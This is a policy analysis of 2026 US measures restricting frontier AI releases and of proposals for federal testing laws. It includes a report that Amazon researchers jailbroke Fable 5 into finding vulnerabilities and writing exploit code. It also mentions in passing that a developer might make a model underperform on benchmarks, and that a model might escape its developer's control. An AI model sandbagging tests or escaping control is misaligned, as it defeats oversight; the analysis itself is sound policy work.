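Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report.

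Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

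The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. A hospital that had just moved its discharge summaries to Fable would have had to switch back to an older one that evening, even if all its doctors were American.

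Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

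The administration gave a very different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By this account, officials sent the letter reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a copy of the letter, wrote that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

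Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported test results that support the company's view of the jailbreak's severity. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Keeping Fable from Chinese spies would therefore have done little to deny them this ability. Anthropic also says that its classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique did not get beyond that margin.

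Anthropic is not neutral, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts its account. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a technique which worked for a minor task might work for a serious one. Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic refused to act when asked, is harder to judge because it depends on private conversations. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick when officials first raised the problem, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and what would have to happen for the controls to end.

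### What export law can compel

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad or releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States (a "deemed export"). The department can impose this requirement immediately by sending the company a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented.

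Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that may end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Neither sets a safety standard for AI models or authorises officials to ban sales to Americans.

It's also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House voted in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

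Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers two replies the government could make. The first is that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct the source code from it.

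The other reply, from Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Instructions for making a cyberweapon could qualify, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would justify controls on dangerous answers. To block every answer, including a discharge summary, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written later, points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs.

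On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Export law works even less well for open-weight models. The rules exempt software that is already widely distributed, and there would be a strong case for applying that exemption to a model anyone can download. Officials would therefore have to act before the developer published the weights.

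### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to revise the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

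The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos was at first available only to approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated wider access with the government.

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline while Anthropic built better ones.

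Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond fixing the fault. It would give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with the government's testers, and provide computing power for their research. Anthropic presents this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. But Lutnick's second letter, which eased the restrictions, cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The June order had made that sort of cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while its best-known product was switched off.

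A lasting problem was that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability.

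### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials approved the users one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the White House's policy. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

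The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios story quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The model came out the next day, 13 days after its limited preview.

The delay was short, at thirteen days, and a preview can give companies that defend critical networks a chance to fix flaws before attackers have the same model. But OpenAI announced no legal order requiring it to wait, and neither it nor the government published a standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet.

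### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it on 4 August with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The government decided not to publish the framework, although the order requires secrecy for the tests but not for the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

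Most public information about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which should reduce the problem METR had when it tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Submitting this late also makes the review more likely to delay a launch, because the model is otherwise ready to sell.

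The framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is its biggest gap, because the release of an open model can't be undone. The exemption may do little harm while the most capable models are closed, but it would matter a great deal if an American company released an open model as good at hacking as Mythos.

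*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the White House to publish the framework. The large companies have read it, while most open-source developers and smaller laboratories have not. Many of these smaller developers would not be covered today, but a start-up hoping to catch up with OpenAI would want to know what storage, logs and delays to budget for.

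Some developers were already cooperating before the framework was ready. Forlini reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. It is less clear how officials have used the framework since August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI, which reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, although the framework may not have been the reason. The order doesn't require the government to disclose which models it has reviewed, so outsiders depend largely on the companies to learn whether Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, went through the process.

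### Is it licensing?

The three American measures come close to licensing in different ways.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release | Before release to trusted partners |
| Legal force | Licence requirement under export law | Government request | Voluntary agreement |
| Published standard for approval | None | None | None |
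| Models affected | Two named models | One family of models | Closed models that officials judge to be covered |

The June letter imposed a licence requirement, but only for foreign users and only after the models were on sale. The GPT-5.6 arrangement looked much more like preclearance, though OpenAI would apparently have broken no law by refusing. Developers that receive similar requests may still feel pressure to comply, because they know what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do.

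That argument is persuasive for June and early July. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's preview, so Trump's opponents are not the only ones making it. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to influence the framework, but it said the government had asked for the limited launch.

The claim is less certain for the period since August. The best test would be for a developer to decline a review and launch anyway. If nothing happened, the framework would be voluntary in practice. Few developers would want to try that after June, and Jessica Ji of CSET said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

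If these restrictions are a form of licensing, they lack some of its usual advantages. A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China can read the pass marks in a national standard before it applies, but an American company with a frontier model has to ask officials whether a secret threshold applies to it and has no published criteria for approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

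### Security and unchecked discretion

The administration argues for a voluntary scheme on the grounds that American companies lead the world in AI and heavy regulation would slow them down. The White House fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this approach with the Biden administration's "top-down" rules and denies that the administration intends to pick winners and losers. A voluntary scheme is also quick to set up and easy to revise, which is an advantage when AI capabilities change every few months.

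There is also a reasonable case for emergency action, because officials could not wait for Congress to pass a law if a jailbreak turned a public model into a cyberweapon. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the military intelligence concern some factual basis. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

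It objects to giving a president this power without rules. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. They could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release, much as Chinese officials can.

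These abuses are hypothetical, but the government's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry about favouritism more concrete. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still in court over the label when the June letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the theory that it was simply punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its models had launched.

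The controls also had a security downside. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend networks and angered Europeans. Anyone deciding whether to issue such an emergency order should weigh the attacks it might prevent against the flaws that defenders will not find while the model is unavailable.

Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to set rules. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

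Court review would have to be very fast to make a difference. Legion LegalTech took 11 days to file its suit, and the restriction lasted 18 days. Court review would also have to cover informal pressure, because when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there is no order for a judge to overturn.

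## Proposals for a federal testing requirement in the United States

Congress could replace the improvised restrictions of June 2026 with a statute. Between June and September, three leading AI companies and several groups of legislators published plans for one, none of which has become law. All the plans focus on the few developers with the most capable models, and nearly all would eventually require testing or outside assessment. They differ mainly on what happens after a bad result, and some would let the company launch the model anyway.

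### OpenAI: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. It proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI can handle the work, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would then have to publish the findings and its response.

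CAISI could not block the release. The law would also set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's plan provision by provision. It concludes that an evaluation is not really a gate if the evaluator cannot withhold permission. Khan argues that in practice CAISI would be a "well-funded government red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) combined with a duty to disclose. Khan especially criticizes the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

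Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has two teams, each of which needs three weeks per model. If four developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two of them after 21 days and the other two after 42. The second two could launch before their evaluations were complete. Submissions could plausibly come this close together, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the same month.

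Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of letting the model through automatically. That would be a better default, since a few weeks' delay would hurt a developer little compared with the harm an untested model could do. OpenAI does have a point, though, because without a deadline an understaffed agency could hold up a model for months even though nobody had decided it was dangerous.

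Under OpenAI's plan, federal agencies would also refuse to use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that skipped the evaluation would lose sales. But as OpenAI describes the rule, a model that was evaluated and did badly might still be eligible.

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane also called for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop, which went further than OpenAI's June plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the requests included compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. But Lehane mentioned such a gate only as a step OpenAI had added for its own Astra model, before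 wider use by staff. For federal law, Lehane referred readers to the June plan, so OpenAI had apparently not changed its position on who decides about a release.

### Anthropic: a power to block, with limits

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June, Amodei compared frontier models with aeroplanes and argued that the models should undergo technical testing and auditing. Under this proposal, the government could have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model did not meet high safety standards. Amodei would limit this power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

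Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their own models and publish the results. They would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their latest risk report.

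A government agency would read the required documents and could act if any were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

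One option in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect well against favouritism, because an official who disliked a company would need a bad evaluation or a missing document to act against it. But it could also leave the agency unable to act if every evaluator missed a danger that the NSA knew about from secret intelligence. Another option would require the agency to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available in an emergency.

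The comparison with aeroplanes is loose, because nobody would have to approve a model before its release. Under the framework, a company would publish a system card when it deploys a model and a risk report at least every six months. The fourth ground for action refers to models "as deployed", which suggests that the agency would often act after a release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Amodei's essay supports that reading, but the framework lists the blocking power under "possible approaches" and leaves room for policymakers to start with something lighter.

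Two days after Anthropic published these proposals, the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos without the independent evaluation or fast court review that Anthropic had proposed.

### Hassabis: a standards body funded by the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the securities industry, that polices brokerages under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests relevant to national security.

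Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first choose whether to share a model, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This requirement would be stricter than anything in OpenAI's plan. Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests were effective, or what a developer could do if it thought its model had failed unfairly.

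The body would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt. Using benchmarks is a sensible way to catch a model that gains dangerous abilities with little computing power, which a threshold based on computing power could miss. However, a developer that wants to avoid the review would have a reason to make its model underperform on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to score well, at least if they want to advertise their models as the best.

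The developers would help write the tests at first. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass them. It might update the tests every quarter, which means a developer could start training against one version and face another at launch, but a fixed test would soon become useless. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger becomes serious enough.

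Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running by the end of the year and described talks with the administration as "very positive". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, found that support for the idea was building but asked whether it was a good one.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

In early June, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp of Roll Call reported that the draft was 269 pages long and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

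Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI. CAISI-licensed private verifiers would audit the developers, and each violation would cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some in the industry objected to what one critic called an "aggressive auditing regime". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would also give CAISI its own legal basis, which it currently lacks.

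On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced one part of this draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they grow:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the model's risks before or at release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
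| Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The reports come every six months regardless of when models are released, so a company could get a report in January, launch a model in March and get the next report in July. The bill partly addresses this by requiring an extra report within seven days if a new ability or other new information overturns the verifier's earlier conclusion. The Commerce Department could also demand an assessment at any time.

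A large developer could not lawfully develop or deploy a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and does not address whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

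The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times Anthropic's, and the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. The department would need to lower it if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, a possibility Anthropic's framework mentions as a reason to add a threshold based on capabilities.

### What counts as safe enough

The verifier has to judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the level is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

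Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 5% chance that it will contribute to an attack costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of an attack to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by $4.5 billion. The definition does not clearly require the safeguard, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. A verifier could recommend it as good practice, but the company would have an argument for refusing.

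The comparison is also very sensitive to forecasts. If the company persuaded the verifier that the benefits would be $200 billion, the same model could carry ten times the risk and still pass. Most people would not want to accept deaths from a biological attack in exchange for extra sales of office software, even if the estimated benefits exceeded the estimated harm. A better rule would also require the company to have taken every precaution that cost little relative to the harm it prevented.

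### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would not require routine approval before release. Its main way to stop a model is an emergency order, which the commerce secretary could use to suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. This power would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, including those too small to need a verifier.

The secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control. A verifier that concludes a model poses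 such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could act on a preliminary judgement by issuing a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within ten days of the order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

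This process would be far more orderly than what happened to Anthropic in June. Every order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

Under this bill, however, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, courts would never review it on other grounds. A shutdown as long as the June restrictions on Fable, which lasted 18 days, could therefore begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence. The hearing offers some protection, but the secretary could choose the hearing officer. A quick court review of any provisional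 order lasting more than a week or two would be a reasonable addition.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if officials used any other method. The ban on other methods might cover informal pressure like that before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, since it extends to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a deployment. But a company that wants to stay on good terms with officials is unlikely to sue them. Officials could also give a different reason for acting, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June.

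### Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a package of AI bills on 21 July. One of them, the Secure AI Development Act, would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The package also included measures on competition and on the energy and water used by data centres (Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

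The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that under the bill, developers would have to give the government access but would not need its approval to launch. The director of the NSA would share guidance on security threats, and developers could decide what to do with it. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so a cheaply trained model could be covered.

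Warner's bill would make access compulsory, whereas it is voluntary under the executive order of 2 June. The bill's approach is close to OpenAI's, except that an intelligence agency would have a leading role. Officials would learn about a dangerous model before its public release, which could at least give them time to warn hospitals and power companies.

### The proposals side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis | FRONTIER Act | Warner |
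|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with the most capable models | Those above 10²⁵ operations and a revenue or spending threshold | Those whose models reach set benchmark scores | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Those whose models have certain capabilities |
| Who tests | CAISI | The developer and an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies | The developer, with a licensed verifier assessing the largest | The federal government |
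| When | Before public release | At release and at regular intervals | Up to 30 days before release | At release, and at least every six months for the largest | Before deployment |
| Standard | No pass mark | No significant risk of catastrophe with safeguards on | The body's own tests | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | No pass mark |
| Who can block | Nobody | An agency, directly or through a court | The body's tests, once passing is compulsory | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Nobody |
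| Appeal | No block to appeal | Fast court review | Not specified | A hearing, then a court once the order is final | No block to appeal |

Only the second stage of Hassabis's proposal would require every frontier model to pass a test before release. Anthropic's plan and the FRONTIER Act would allow release by default but give the government a way to intervene.

### A dangerous result ten days before launch

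Suppose a tester finds, ten days before a planned launch, that a new model can guide an unskilled criminal through breaking into a hospital's computers and locking its patient records, and that the safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The developer is one of the largest, and its managers would prefer to keep the launch date.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend fixes, and the company's managers would decide whether to wait for them. They would have to publish the finding and their response. Announcing that a model helps people attack hospitals would be so embarrassing, and so damaging in a later lawsuit, that most companies would probably delay, but the plan would not stop a company that chose to launch anyway. Under Warner's bill, the NSA director could send guidance, but the managers could still launch on time.

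If Congress adopted the strongest version of Anthropic's plan, the agency could act on the evaluator's finding and forbid the launch. If the agency had to go to court instead, it would need a temporary order within ten days. The company's lawyers would point out that the framework refers to risks from models "as deployed", and this one had not been deployed. Amodei plainly intends the government to be able to block such a release, so a bill based on the framework should use clearer wording.

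In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, a voluntary review might produce the finding, and the company could ignore it. In the second stage, the model would presumably fail, and nobody could deploy it in the United States until it passed. The company might still launch it elsewhere, and if it released the model's weights abroad, American criminals could download them.

The outcome under the FRONTIER Act depends on how much harm the verifier thinks an attack could cause. If one attack could seriously injure more than 50 patients, the verifier might find an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would then have to alert the secretary at least seven days before launch, leaving time for a provisional order. The company could repair the safeguards in the following weeks and apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

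But suppose the verifier expects a hundred separate attacks, each costing one hospital $20 million. The total damage would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold, so the secretary could not issue an order. The verifier could still file an extra report, and the bill's deadlines would allow this sequence:

| Day | Latest date for each step |
|---|---|
| 10 days before launch | The verifier decides that its earlier assessment no longer holds |
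| 3 days before launch | The verifier sends its report to the company and the government |
| Launch | Nothing in this procedure requires the company to wait |
| 4 days after launch | The company replies with its plans |
| 11 days after launch | The verifier gives its opinion of those plans |
| 18 days after launch | The company sends its response and that opinion to the government |

The bill penalizes a company that fails to respond, but sets no specific penalty for responding and then launching with weak safeguards. The Commerce Department's rules might require some corrections. If they don't, a company could release a harmful but not catastrophic model on schedule, before the paperwork is finished.

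### State laws

Any federal law would also have to settle what happens to state laws on frontier AI. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the requirements those laws share and then override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions it covered. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, argues that overriding state law should be "surgical".

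The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside auditing and verification, or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this provision. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection.

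A single national rule is easier for companies to follow, and a model released in California reaches every other state anyway. However, Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan Congress might override state laws years before the federal system worked. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. It would override state laws without delay but give existing large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks. The largest would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work. If the bill became law in January 2027 and that licence came in the autumn, the requirement might not apply until autumn 2028. Congress could avoid most of the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

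### Whose interests the company plans serve

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Stanciuc similarly argued, in discussing OpenAI, that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

Each company's plan would suit it fairly well. OpenAI's would leave it in charge of its own releases. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* interpreted Altman's visit to Washington in June as an attempt to get money for testing while resisting a compulsory licence. Anthropic already publishes system cards and gives METR unusual access, so much of its framework would burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself. Under Hassabis's plan, the companies would fund their own overseer and help write its first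 tests.

Khan also raises two specific concerns about OpenAI's plan. OpenAI defines safety narrowly, as protection from the most extreme dangers, and so leaves out fraud, privacy, discrimination and other problems that impose daily costs on a company with many customers. CAISI would formally write the methods for measuring progress towards AI that improves itself, but it would write them with the companies and rely on their data. Khan thinks this could give the companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law, because whoever defines the measurement largely defines what counts as dangerous.

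On competition, the companies mainly reply that small developers would be exempt. Lehane wants the rules limited to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and all three plans leave out developers far from the frontier. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that tying the rules to research spending protects smaller innovators. This is persuasive for a start-up that builds a hospital tool on someone else's model, but less so for a company about to train its first frontier model, which would have to pay for evaluations and audits just as it was trying to catch up. Khan calls this a tollbooth and points out that its effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

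Lehane also replies, more convincingly, that the leading laboratories already set most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. The alternative to an imperfect law is often a company policy that managers can reinterpret when they want to launch.

The plans also include terms that could hurt the people and companies proposing them. Anthropic proposes fines that rise with global revenue, and Hassabis would eventually bar models that fail their tests from the US market. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's plan was much better than expected, though a lot would depend on the details. The companies' self-interest is a reason to examine those details, starting with missed deadlines and control over the tests, but it isn't a good reason to reject compulsory testing, which Warner also supports and which would cost the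 companies money.

### The stalled bills

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Majority Leader John Thune. Semafor reported that the bill was considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within days. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text.

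The talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The lack of agreement ruled out a committee vote before the November election and left only the short session between the election and January. Cruz was "frustrated" by the delay.

Judging by their public descriptions of the bill, the senators may disagree about which risks it should cover. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of guardrails for the risks of AI systems. On Cruz's description, the bill might not apply to a model that helps criminals launch cyberattacks on hospitals. That would be odd, because such attacks had done much to get Congress interested in AI, as the title of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks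 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggests.

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and sets out a procedure for stopping a dangerous model. The House sent it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

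## Licensed private verifiers: California and Illinois

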